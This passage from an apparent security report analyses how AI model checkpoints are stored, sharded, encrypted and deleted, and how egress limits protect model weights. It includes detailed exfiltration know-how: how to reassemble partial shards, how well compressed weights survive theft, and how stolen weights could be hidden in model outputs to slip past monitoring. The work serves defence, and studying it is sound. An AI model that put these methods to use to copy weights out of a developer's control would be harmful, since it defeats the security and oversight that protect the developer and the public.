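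A recovered model therefore differs slightly from the one that crashed. To test whether this harms training, Han and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights and interrupted it about every 3,000 steps. Its prediction errors fell much as they did in an uninterrupted run. The researchers expect recovery to work at least as well for larger models, but did not test this. Only the base checkpoints are copies of the model. The gradient files contain no weights, so they are almost worthless to a thief.

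Deleting old copies safely is difficult because machines finish at different times. Suppose one machine has saved base checkpoint 8 in memory and immediately deletes checkpoint 7 and the gradients that followed it, while other machines are still uploading checkpoint 8. If the first machine then fails, the job can't use checkpoint 8 because the remote copy is incomplete. It has to go back to checkpoint 7 in remote storage, but some of the gradients needed to move forward from there are gone.

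TierCheck avoids this with a shared marker, the "watermark":

1. Each machine uploads its files and adds a small file to show that it has finished.
2. A coordinating process checks that all of these are present, then publishes a final marker for the whole checkpoint.
3. It raises the watermark to that checkpoint and notifies every machine.
4. Each machine deletes the older base checkpoints from its own memory and its neighbor's, along with the gradients that they no longer need.

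So the slowest upload determines how long the copies stay in memory. If remote storage is down for an hour, the watermark can't move and the old copies have to remain.

It is less clear what remains in remote storage. The published clean-up rules don't include deleting old base checkpoints there, and they keep remote gradients for one extra interval. But in a test with a 20-billion-weight model, remote storage rose to 570 GiB while a new base checkpoint arrived, then fell to 228 GiB, the size of a single base checkpoint. The prototype must therefore have deleted more than the rules describe. A company that adopts such a system should check which files its remote storage actually contains.

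### The 16-GPU test

Han and colleagues tested TierCheck on four machines with four Nvidia A800 GPUs each. They compared it with Gemini, DataStates-LLM and CheckFreq, a 2021 system that saves the full state and writes it to disk while training continues. The recovery times below are for a GPT-2-style model with 20 billion weights.

| System | Time per save | Shortest interval that slows training by at most 3.5% | Recovery from a software crash | Recovery from a machine failure | Recovery from a rack failure |
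|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckFreq | 19.6–20.0 s | 21–22 steps | 60.5 s | 60.5 s | 60.5 s |
| Gemini | 13.8–16.7 s | 11 steps | 33.3 s | 33.3 s | 33.3 s |
| DataStates-LLM | 11.5–12.9 s | 11–12 steps | 35.9 s | 35.9 s | 35.9 s |
| TierCheck | 3.1–3.2 s | 5 steps | 8.8 s | 18.4 s | 23.9 s |

TierCheck outperforms similar systems at saving largely because it saves less data, since most of its saves contain only compressed gradients. It still slowed training by 10.7 to 15.1 percent when it recorded every step of a 40-billion-weight model.

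The comparison with Gemini is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Gemini's code isn't public, so Han and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. After a failure, their version writes the contents of its memory to the shared file system and then reads everything back. This removes the main benefit of a design meant to recover from memory and explains why Gemini's recovery time is the same in all three cases. The test also used only four machines, too few to show how the watermark would behave with thousands, where a slow upload is much more likely.

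For security, the useful result is that a job can protect almost every step while writing a full checkpoint only once in 50.

### How many copies exist at once

The table below counts copies for a run the size of Llama 3's, with 405 billion weights on 2,048 machines. It assumes that:

- A new full checkpoint has just reached host memory and is on its way to the neighbors and to remote storage.
- The previous checkpoint is complete everywhere except in the second region, which is one checkpoint behind.
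- Each place keeps only its latest complete checkpoint, except that host memory keeps the previous one until the new one is safe in remote storage.
- The machines together hold the optimizer state once.

| Place | Three tiers, as in TierCheck | Longer chain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 1 full (the live state) | 1 full | Documented |
| Host memory | 2 full | 2 full | Documented |
| Neighbors' memory | 1 full, 1 partial | 1 full, 1 partial | Documented |
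| Local disks | None | 1 full | Inferred |
| Shared file system | None | 1 full | Inferred |
| Remote object storage | 1 full, 1 partial | 1 full, 1 partial | Documented |
| Second region | None | 1 full, 1 partial | Inferred |
| Total | 5 full, 2 partial | 8 full, 3 partial | |

"Documented" means a published design works this way, and "inferred" means the count follows from the assumptions. TierCheck's measurements fit the first column. In its test, one machine's part of a base checkpoint was 57 GiB, and checkpoint memory use peaked at 228 GiB per machine, enough for three such parts (two of its own and one from its neighbor) plus the recorded gradients.

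GPU memory also holds 127 further sets of the working weights in a run like Llama 3's, and reinforcement learning can add more. During Reflection's run, up to 8,576 GPUs generated the model's practice attempts, while at most 1,920 did the training. The generating GPUs fetched new weights directly from the training GPUs' memory and passed them on to one another to reduce traffic. The 8,576 GPUs would have held 134 running copies of the model if each copy took up 64 GPUs, the number Reflection generally used per rack, or 1,072 if each took up only 8.

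These totals overstate the number of separate targets. In the longer chain, five of the eight full copies are on the training machines, and the same administrator rights give access to all five. Each of these copies is also split across 2,048 machines, so a 5.67 TB checkpoint takes up only about 2.8 GB on each. The shared file system and the two buckets each hold a whole checkpoint behind a different set of permissions, so they add more risk than the extra copies in memory.

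The assumption that each place keeps only the latest checkpoint lowers the totals more than any other. If the bucket keeps every backup, one backup every 30 minutes for 54 days produces 2,592 full copies, and a second region doubles that number. The in-memory tiers can't hold nearly as many copies because their capacity is limited.

### Copies that outlive their purpose

Some copies remain after they are no longer needed, usually because the software that should delete them has stopped running or no longer has a record of them.

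| Leftover copy | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory after a crash | DLRover, an open-source training tool, reloads the checkpoint from shared memory once the job restarts. Reflection's checkpointing program also outlives the job. | If nobody restarts the job, the data stay until some program frees the memory or the machine reboots. |
| Memory-based disk in Google's system | The disk belongs to a driver that runs separately from the job. Removing the driver's configuration frees the memory. | The last checkpoint of a finished job may stay until another job starts on that machine. |
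| Neighbor's copy | TierCheck deletes it only when a newer checkpoint is complete in remote storage. | The last checkpoint of a run has no successor, so this rule never deletes it. |
| Local disk of a machine in repair | Mazzie describes checkpoints on local disks. Reflection hands some faulty machines to the vendor. | A repair company could receive a disk with part of a checkpoint on it. |
| Incomplete upload | TierCheck ignores uploads without the final marker when it recovers. | The files probably stay in the bucket, since the clean-up rules don't mention them. |
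| Copy in a second region | None of the systems described here handles it. | Deleting the original may leave this copy in place. |

Checkpoints left in memory after a crash are common but short-lived. Reflection's first training phase had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, and each crash could leave a checkpoint in memory, but the restarted job soon reused the space. A machine removed from the job for repair loses the contents of its memory the first time its power is cut.

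A machine that has been swapped out of a job could still have checkpoints on its local disk. TierCheck's coordinator sends deletion notices only to machines in the job, so a local-disk system that worked the same way could not reach the removed machine. This example combines details from two companies, and nothing in Reflection's report indicates that its local disks held checkpoints. Other companies that do store checkpoints on local disks should erase the disks, or destroy their encryption keys, before a machine leaves the building.

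An incomplete upload can be almost as useful to a thief as a complete one. If 2,047 of 2,048 machines finish uploading and the last one crashes, the checkpoint never gets its final marker, and the recovery software ignores it. The bucket still contains more than 99.9 percent of the data, but an inventory that counts only checkpoints with the marker would miss it.

A company can reduce the number of leftover checkpoints by separating temporary ones from permanent ones at the start. Google's *ML Flashpoint* does this with a separate system for frequent checkpoints used only for crash recovery. The company can then delete everything in the temporary area on a fixed schedule, without deciding which files someone might still want.

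### What encryption protects

Encryption protects different things at each tier, and in most of them it protects against the loss of hardware more than against an intruder.

| Tier | Usual encryption | What it stops | Who can still read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and host memory | None, unless the company uses special hardware for encrypted computing | With that hardware, some attacks by the host's administrators | The training job and the checkpointing program; without that hardware, administrators too |
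| Transfer to a neighbor | Optional | Eavesdropping on the network | Software and administrators on both machines |
| Local disk | Disk encryption | Reading a stolen or discarded drive | Anyone with sufficient rights on the running machine |
| Shared file system | Disk encryption, and optional encryption of traffic | Reading stolen drives or network traffic | Every account with permission to open the files |
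| Object storage and second region | Encryption by the storage service | Reading the provider's drives | Every account with permission to read and decrypt the files |

Dell's *Data Security in Transit*, part of a security paper for a machine-learning service, states that disk encryption protects data if someone steals the system, a drive goes missing in transit, or a technician replaces a failed drive. Dell lets customers decide whether to encrypt network traffic as well, and warns that doing so can reduce performance.

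None of this helps when an attacker has the checkpointing service's credentials. That service has to read old checkpoints to restart a job, so its account normally has permission to decrypt them. The storage service decrypts files for any account with that permission, and it can't distinguish a thief using the credentials from the checkpointing service itself.

This also undoes much of the protection that comes from dividing a checkpoint among machines. In Google Cloud's guide, a single service account has access to the bucket, and the checkpointing driver uses that account on every machine. An intruder who took over the driver on one machine would find only a few gigabytes of each checkpoint in that machine's memory, but could probably download whole checkpoints from the bucket.

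Encrypting the files before upload helps only if the account that can read them can't also get the key, and a service that restores jobs automatically usually can get both. Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them elsewhere, but an intruder who stays on the machine can request new ones just as the service does. Short-lived credentials can also interrupt training. Reflection's expired mid-run and crashed the job, and the team had to add automatic retries.

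A better arrangement is to let the training machines upload checkpoints but not read them back, and to require separate approval for a restore. With public-key encryption, the machines can hold only the encryption key, while the decryption key stays elsewhere. The burden of approving restores depends on how often the job restores from remote storage. Reflection restarted the whole job from a stored checkpoint about five times a day, so a person would have had to approve restores day and night. A system like TierCheck reads remote storage mainly after a rack failure, which makes human approval much more practical. Google's Replicator would need some changes first, because it examines the bucket after every restart to find the newest complete checkpoint.

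Even an account that can only write to the checkpoint bucket needs protection. AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* warns that the checkpointing software loads checkpoints with pickle, a Python format whose files can run arbitrary code when loaded. Someone who can alter a checkpoint in the bucket may be able to run code on the training cluster the next time a job restores it, and then read the weights in memory. The company can prevent this by signing each checkpoint when saving it, using a key that the storage account can't use, and checking the signature before loading the file.

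## Sharded checkpoints: how the files fit together and what a part is worth

A checkpoint of a large model is usually a folder with thousands of files. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system ByteDance uses to save such folders, including those of a 405-billion-weight model on 8,960 GPUs. Each GPU writes one file for its share of the weights, one for its share of the optimizer state and one for small extras, so a single save produces about 27,000 files. At 14 bytes per weight, one GPU's share of the weights and optimizer state is about 630 MB.

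Sharding gives little protection against theft, even though a thief who took one such share would have only about 0.01 percent of the model. Standard software puts the shards back together automatically, and some models still work with parts missing.

### Four ways to split a model

A leading model doesn't fit on one GPU, so developers divide it, usually in several ways at once. Most of a layer's weights form matrices, and each GPU can hold some rows or columns of every matrix (tensor parallelism). Each GPU can also hold whole layers and pass its results to the next GPU (pipeline parallelism). In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Each GPU can hold some of the experts (expert parallelism). To save memory, ZeRO and similar methods lay all the weights end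 to end in one list and cut it into equal ranges, regardless of where one matrix ends and the next begins.

Suppose a model has two layers, A and B, and each is a single 4 by 4 matrix. The numbers below are labels for the 32 weights:

| Row | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 17, 18, 19, 20 |
| Second | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 21, 22, 23, 24 |
| Third | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 25, 26, 27, 28 |
| Bottom | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 29, 30, 31, 32 |

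Each way of splitting the model puts different weights in the first shard:

| Split | Weights in the first shard | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Slices of each matrix, 2 GPUs | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14, 17, 18, 21, 22, 25, 26, 29, 30 | The left half of both layers |
| Whole layers, 2 GPUs | 1 to 16 | All of layer A and none of layer B |
| Whole experts, 2 GPUs, if the second layer also had an expert C | 1 to 32 | Expert B, plus layer A, which both GPUs need |
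| Flat ranges, 3 GPUs | 1 to 11 | Two and three-quarter rows of layer A |

In the Llama 3 run, Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs by cutting every matrix into 8 slices and the 126 layers into 16 groups. It split the optimizer state into flat ranges, and each GPU's range covered about 25 million weights.

### Why any cluster can reassemble the pieces

A checkpoint has to work on machines other than the ones that wrote it. Faulty machines drop out of the job, later training phases use fewer GPUs, and an evaluation may need only a handful. Over six months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 cases in which a job resumed its main training with a different split, 13,080 in which a checkpoint moved to another training phase, and 19,844 in which an evaluation job loaded one, or about 190 cases a day in total.

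Training libraries therefore include reassembly as a standard function. *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), part of the manual for the widely used library PyTorch, explains how to save a model on one arrangement of machines and load it on another. NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package* documents the same function for NVIDIA's library.

ByteCheckpoint writes one metadata file per checkpoint. For each shard, this file lists the name of the matrix, where in the matrix the shard starts, how large it is, and which bytes of which file contain it. In the small example, the left half of A would be a block of 4 rows and 2 columns starting at (0, 0), counting from zero. The flat range from 1 to 11 isn't a rectangle, so ByteCheckpoint lists it as a 2 by 4 block starting at (0, 0) and a 1 by 3 block starting at (2, 0). When a job loads the checkpoint, each GPU compares the part it needs with this list and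 reads only the bytes that overlap.

Converting directly between ten ways of splitting a checkpoint would take 90 separate converters. Lian, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Checkpointing*, use a common format instead. Their software joins the pieces of each matrix and saves the complete matrix and its two Adam statistics in three files, which any later job can split in whatever way it needs. Developers used the system to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, and Microsoft's Phi-3.

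Some conversions leave a new copy of the weights behind, which matters for security. Lian and colleagues' software saves its result, so it adds another complete set of weights to storage. ByteDance's older scripts also added a copy. They downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the new version, a process that took between 10 and 31 minutes on average. ByteCheckpoint rearranges the data while loading it and stores nothing extra.

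Sharding is therefore not a secrecy measure, because it encrypts nothing and leaves the instructions for reassembly in the same folder as the shards. Removing the metadata file from one checkpoint would hardly help, because every other checkpoint from the same training session has an identical file. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMTailor* that jobs using DeepSpeed typically shard the optimizer state but save the weights in a single file, so that the model is ready to run at any time.

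### Missing layers, slices and ranges

A thief may still end up with an incomplete set of files, for example if the company notices the transfer and stops it. Research on pruning, in which developers delete parts of a model to make it cheaper to run, gives some idea of what an incomplete set is worth.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes tests that removed one layer at a time from several open models. Removing any one of a few layers made almost no difference, including early ones in Qwen models and some deeper ones in Llama models. Removing certain others sharply lowered math and programming scores, though the models still summarized text about as well as before. Attempts to repair pruned models left them short of their original reasoning ability, which the paper calls a "persistent recovery gap."

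A missing shard can do more damage than that. If it holds one of Llama 3's 16 groups of layers, about eight consecutive layers are gone. If it holds the table that converts tokens into numbers, the rest of the model can't process any text until someone supplies or trains a replacement, even though the table has only about 2.1 billion weights in the largest Llama 3 model, or half a percent of the total.

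With the other two splits, the likely effect depends on how widely the missing weights are spread. A missing slice damages every layer in its group, so errors can build up from one layer to the next. A missing flat range of 25 million weights affects 0.006 percent of the model, in one or two matrices, and would probably do little harm, but it could do more because a few weights matter far more than the rest. These estimates follow from how the splits work, and a direct test could prove them wrong.

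### Missing experts

Mixture-of-experts models seem to tolerate missing weights best. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei keeps a model in service when a processor fails. If the processor held the only copy of some experts, the system can stop the router from choosing them, and the router picks the next-best ones. DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, could lose one thirty-second of its experts this way with minimal loss of accuracy. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports that losing a single expert in a single layer caused no reliable drop in performance on the topic that expert normally handled, perhaps because the others compensated.

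For larger gaps, which experts are missing matters a great deal. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed up to half of the experts from two large open models without retraining the models. Their method, REAP, removes the experts that contribute least to a layer's output when the router uses them. They compared it with the simpler rule of removing the experts the router uses least often. The table gives average scores on coding tests.

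| Model | Experts removed | Score with REAP | Score after removing the least-used experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (complete: 63.6%) | 25% | 62.4% | 51.6% |
| | 50% | 61.9% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2 (complete: 63.1%) | 25% | 64.0% | 28.4% |
| | 50% | 62.4% | 5.6% |

Half of a model's experts can have almost all of its coding skill or almost none of it, depending on which half. REAP has to run the complete model on sample text to rank the experts. A thief with an incomplete set of files can't do that, and has to use whatever experts those files contain.

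Even a well-chosen set of experts preserves some skills better than others. Kimi K2's score on multiple-choice tests fell from 78.0 to 64.3 percent when half of its experts were removed. When Lasby and colleagues ranked the experts using general web text instead of code, coding scores collapsed, and some of the pruned models no longer produced coherent answers. The good results in the table also matter to defenders, because companies prune their own models to run them more cheaply. A pruned version at half the size can be worth nearly as much to a thief as the original and needs the same protection.

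Some models degrade steadily rather than suddenly as experts are removed. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, and *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that its score on a difficult knowledge and reasoning test fell almost linearly with the number of experts removed.

Developers can also influence what knowledge is lost when an expert is missing. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents a way to train models that concentrates knowledge about hazardous biology in particular experts. Removing those experts from one model lowered its score on a test of such knowledge from 79.4 to 64.3 percent and its general knowledge score by only 1 point. In a comparison run, removing the same number of other experts changed both scores by 0.7 points. A company with such a model could store the hazardous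 experts separately, so that a thief who got only the rest would have a somewhat less dangerous model. But 64.3 percent is still far above the 25 percent that guessing would give.

### Neighboring checkpoints can fill the gaps

An incomplete checkpoint may be easier to repair if the thief also has parts of the one before or after it. *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the similarity between neighboring checkpoints to save storage space. It stores one complete set of 16-bit weights as a base and then records only the weights that have changed. In GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, about 15 percent of the weights differed between steps 500 and 501. Most updates in a single step are too small to change a weight once it is rounded to 16 bits.

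The system uses one bit per weight to mark whether it changed and two bytes for each weight that did. If a fraction *c* of *n* weights changed, the number of bytes is

$$S=\frac{n}{8}+2cn$$

compared with 2*n* for the full set. At 15 percent, this makes the file 4.7 times smaller. In a test that started from a base at step 25,000, the files were still more than 8 times smaller over the next ten steps, so no more than about 6 percent of the weights can have differed from the base. A thief who had the base would gain little from the later files, which are nearly useless without it.

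The checkpoints a company keeps are usually far more than ten steps apart. Two tests of crash recovery cover longer gaps. In *LLMTailor*, Sun and colleagues combined the odd-numbered layers from one checkpoint with the even-numbered layers from the next, saved 50 or 100 steps later, and then continued training. Qwen2.5-7B finished with 72.9 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, versus 73.1 percent for an uninterrupted run. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 percent either way. The extra training may have repaired some damage before the models were scored.

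In *LayerCheck*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tracked the model's prediction error from the moment of recovery. Their system saves a layer only when it has changed enough, typically about every 200 steps, so a recovered model combines layers saved at many different times. After three such recoveries, the error was still within 0.54 percent of an uninterrupted run's. In the test with Qwen2.5-7B, the system wrote 319 layers over 277 saves, an average of just over one layer each. Someone listing only complete checkpoints could therefore overlook a nearly current model spread over many folders.

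Shards from neighboring checkpoints seem able to partly replace one another after a theft, but this is an inference from two tests. Both tests used finished models of at most 8 billion weights in further training, where updates are small, and both swapped whole layers. Weights change faster early in a main training run, so checkpoints saved days apart would fit together less well.

If the inference holds, keeping a series of checkpoints weakens whatever protection an incomplete set gives. Suppose a thief gets a random 90 percent of the shards of each checkpoint. With one checkpoint, 10 percent of the model is missing. With three neighboring checkpoints, the chance that a given part is missing from all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the gap shrinks to 0.1 percent. The gap doesn't shrink if the same part is missing every time. A company that divides its checkpoints among several storage systems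 should keep the same part of every checkpoint in the same system, so that an intruder in one system finds only different versions of the same layers.

### What the files reveal besides weights

The metadata a job needs to load a checkpoint also describes the model. In Lian and colleagues' format, the name of each matrix indicates its function, and ByteCheckpoint also records each matrix's full dimensions. Anyone who reads this one small metadata file can work out how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how many experts each contains. Configuration files add the settings the developers chose, the history of the run and the current learning rate (the overall step size).

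ByteCheckpoint also saves the state of the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model. This state includes the run's position in the data, the locations of the datasets, the proportions in which the run mixes them, and a little of the training text, which the loader has read into a buffer but not yet used. Wan and colleagues put the whole state at about 1 GB for a loader with four reading processes. A thief would learn from it how the developers put the training data together.

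The weights can also reveal some of this know-how, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but only as that one model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds later if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months, so a recent method can be very valuable to a competitor.

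The RAND researchers think a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 but its know-how only at level 2 of a parallel scale. A checkpoint folder contains both, so anyone who copies it for one also gets the other. A limit on outbound data that would delay the theft of terabytes of weights wouldn't stop someone from taking the descriptive files, which hold only a few kilobytes of settings.

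An evaluation job needs the weights and the architecture, but not the data mix or the learning rate. ByteCheckpoint already keeps the data loader's state in separate files, so a company could leave those files out of the copies it provides for evaluation. Evaluation accounted for more than half of the cases Wan and colleagues counted.

### Splits that do protect the weights

A split keeps the weights secret only if someone with too few pieces can learn nothing from them. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, has this property. To divide a 16-bit number into two shares, a computer picks a random number between 0 and 65,535 as one share. It subtracts this from the original to get the other share, adding 65,536 if the result is negative. If the original is 5,000 and the random number is 41,000, the other share is 29,536. Adding the two shares and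 subtracting 65,536 gives 5,000. Either share alone is a random number that fits every possible original equally well.

Shamir's version lets any *k* of *n* shares recover the secret. For any two of three, the computer hides the number *s* in the equation of a line with a random slope *a*, using remainders after division by a large prime *p*:

$$f(x)=s+ax \bmod p$$

The three holders receive *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). Any two of these points determine the line and therefore *s*, but a single point is compatible with every value of *s*.

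Each share has to be as large as the secret. Three shares of a 5.67 TB checkpoint take up 17 TB, and a restart has to read 11.3 TB. Encrypting the checkpoint with a single key and splitting only the 32-byte key into shares requires storing and reading much less data. The protection then depends on the encryption, which is reasonable to rely on.

Separate keys for each shard give weaker protection. A thief with 90 percent of the keys could read 90 percent of the weights, and a mixture-of-experts model might still work with the rest missing. If the company lost even one key, its own copy would also have a permanent gap.

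| Method | What a thief can read | Storage for a 5.67 TB checkpoint | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shards | Every shard the thief has | 5.67 TB | None |
| Separate key for each shard | Every shard for which the thief also has the key | 5.67 TB | Thousands of keys to manage |
| Weights shared, any 2 of 3 | Nothing with one share, everything with two | 17 TB | Three times the storage and twice the reading |
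| One key for the checkpoint, shared any 2 of 3 | Nothing with one key share, everything with the files and two key shares | 5.67 TB | Two key holders needed for every restore |

None of these methods protects the weights while the model is running, because the GPUs have to compute with the actual weights. Computing directly on secret shares is possible but far too slow for training a large model.

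Every restore needs two key holders, so sharing the key works better for checkpoints that a company keeps for months and rarely opens than for the newest one, which the training job may need within minutes.

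## Anthropic's outbound data limits and the studies that test them

Model weights are much larger than most data stolen over a network, so a company can protect them by limiting how fast data may leave the systems that hold them. In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had introduced preliminary restrictions of this kind, called egress limits. Researchers have since found that a thief could shorten the delay by compressing the weights, and that a company could restore some of it by checking its models' outputs. However, a training run that saves checkpoints outside the protected systems needs thousands of times more bandwidth than a useful limit allows.

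### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic introduced its limits on outbound data with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It designed the security part of ASL-3 to stop criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders from stealing weights. The scope excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

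The limits cap the rate of outbound traffic from the environments that hold the weights. If a transfer uses an unusual amount of bandwidth, security systems can block it. Anthropic's goal, still unmet in May 2025, was to make it very difficult for a thief to get the weights out unnoticed, even after taking over much of the company's network. It expected to reach that goal by tightening the limits over time.

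Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the outbound data limits as experimental, whereas many of the company's other new controls followed common practice. To set the limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, which had the early benefit of helping them detect and respond to attacks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the limits only as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It also lists a separate control that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, which is especially important for checkpoints. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the company's next report, the limits were still among ten listed controls. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without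 revealing which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have exceptions. Anthropic's descriptions of the limits also omit the permitted rate, and none of the studies below measured Anthropic's own systems.

### How long a theft would take

Ryan Greenblatt argued for limits on outbound data in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Stolen emails or source code are small enough to send through almost any connection. Model weights are much larger, so a strict enough limit might prevent their theft even if the attacker controlled every server behind it. Greenblatt assumed the basic idea was already well known.

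RAND's report from the same year includes limits built into the hardware among its SL4 measures, but the experts it interviewed disagreed about whether rate limits work. Their effectiveness depends largely on how small the weights can be made and still be worth stealing.

The transfer time is the number of bits to send divided by the permitted rate. The table uses a limit of 10 megabits per second, or 108 GB a day, and the 405-billion-weight model from earlier sections.

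| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 5.67 TB | 52.5 days |
| 16-bit weights | 0.81 TB | 7.5 days |
| 4-bit weights | 0.2 TB | 45 hours |
| A tenth of the 16-bit size | 0.08 TB | 18 hours |
| 16-bit weights compressed 16-fold | 0.05 TB | 11 hours |

A defender should ignore the first row, since a thief can leave out the optimizer state and the master copy. Researchers dispute the last row. If 16-fold compression works on a leading model, the company has less than half a day to notice the theft and stop it. Making the same theft take a year would require a limit of about 13 kilobits per second, which is slower than a mid-1990s telephone modem.

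### How low a limit can go

A company that serves customers can't set its outbound data limit below the amount of data it needs to send them. Greenblatt argued that this amount might be surprisingly small compared with the weights. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Greenblatt guessed that a developer's best model would generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, because a developer with more demand than that would do better to train a stronger model.

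The company can also compress what it sends. In Greenblatt's design, the strong model runs in an inner data center, and a weaker model, which the company can afford to lose, runs both there and in an outer one. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, and the inner data center sends only the information needed to correct those predictions. A token to which the weaker model gave a probability *p* takes about

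$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. At a probability of 90 percent, that is 0.15 bits, compared with about 17 bits to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000. The outer data center reverses the process and sends the customer ordinary text.

An appendix to *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* estimates how small compression could make the output of an imagined future model with 100 TB of weights. If the model wrote a short book for every person on Earth, it would generate 800 trillion tokens. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. A small experiment by Fabien Roger achieved compression below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights.

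Greenblatt, who disclaimed any expertise in security, gave the proposal about a 25 percent chance of cheaply ruling out any theft that doesn't involve physically breaching the data center's security, and a 60 percent chance of being a useful line of defense. Greenblatt later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favor smaller models that generate more text, though much of that text is internal reasoning that doesn't have to leave the data center.

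More recent figures are less favorable. Rinberg (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, roughly the size of a leading model. An outbound limit just high enough for that text would therefore let someone steal a whole model in a day. One reader objected that people would notice such a theft because every request to OpenAI would fail for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed and said the limit is meant to prevent thefts that finish before anyone can respond.

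Compressing outbound text would make the weights take longer to steal. Rinberg and co-authors losslessly compressed real chatbot conversations to 9 percent of their original size by adapting the predicting model to each subject, which would extend the one day to about 11. On math and coding problems, asking the model to restate its answer as briefly as possible reduced the size to about 3 percent, which would extend the time to about 33 days.

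The accompanying paper, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), goes much further. A small model attempts a problem, then asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about the attempt. Only the ten answers have to leave the protected data center. Depending on the test, the small model then solved between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had missed but stronger models could solve. The large model's answers often added little, however. On grade-school math, the small model solved 23 percent of these problems with the large model's answers and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. Rinberg doesn't consider the method ready for production.

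### How far a thief can compress the weights

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied the thief's side of the problem. They assume that an attacker has taken over a server that answers customers, can read the unencrypted weights, and can't enter the building. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker hides the weights in the model's answers to accounts that the attacker controls. The number of days this takes is

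$$T=\frac{c\,M}{E\,N\,s}$$

Here *M* is the size of the weights in bits, *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The factor *c* is the fraction of the original size that remains after compression. The paper defines *c* as the reduction in size, but it uses a value of 1/32, so *c* must be the remaining fraction. Using 32 instead would make compression lengthen the theft, giving a time about 1,000 times too long.

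If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the attack each day, the chance that the thief finishes first is

$$P=(1-p)^T\approx e^{-pT}$$

Brown and colleagues chose values for a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. They allowed the attacker up to 200,000 accounts and up to a tenth of the output, and set the daily chance of detection at 0.1 percent. At the top of those ranges, the formulas give these results:

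| What each account receives per day | Days at full size | Chance of success | Time at 1/32 of the size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same and one image | 118 | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | Over 99.9% |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 0.16 | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

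Compression matters most for a service that sends only text. If a service also sends audio or video, a thief can hide so much data in it that even the uncompressed weights get out within a week. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest putting image and voice generation on separate servers, so that the machines with the language model's weights need to send only text.

The assumed daily chance of detection matters as much as compression. The thief's chance of success falls exponentially with the detection rate multiplied by the time the theft takes, so a tenfold higher rate cancels out tenfold compression. With compressed weights and a text-only service, raising the rate from 0.1 to 1 percent a day cuts the thief's chance of success from 83 to 15 percent. The 0.1 percent is a guess, and the model keeps it fixed no matter how much data the thief sends. The model also leaves out the computing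 that compression requires on the hacked servers, which a defender might notice.

The thief can compress the weights more than an ordinary user would because the result doesn't need to run efficiently, or even run well at first. Brown and colleagues replace small groups of weights with references to a shared table of typical values, then do the same for the remaining error. After the theft, the thief decompresses the weights and briefly trains the model to repair the damage from compression. The researchers tested this on two versions of Qwen2, an open model, and scored them on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing scores 25 percent.

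| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5% |
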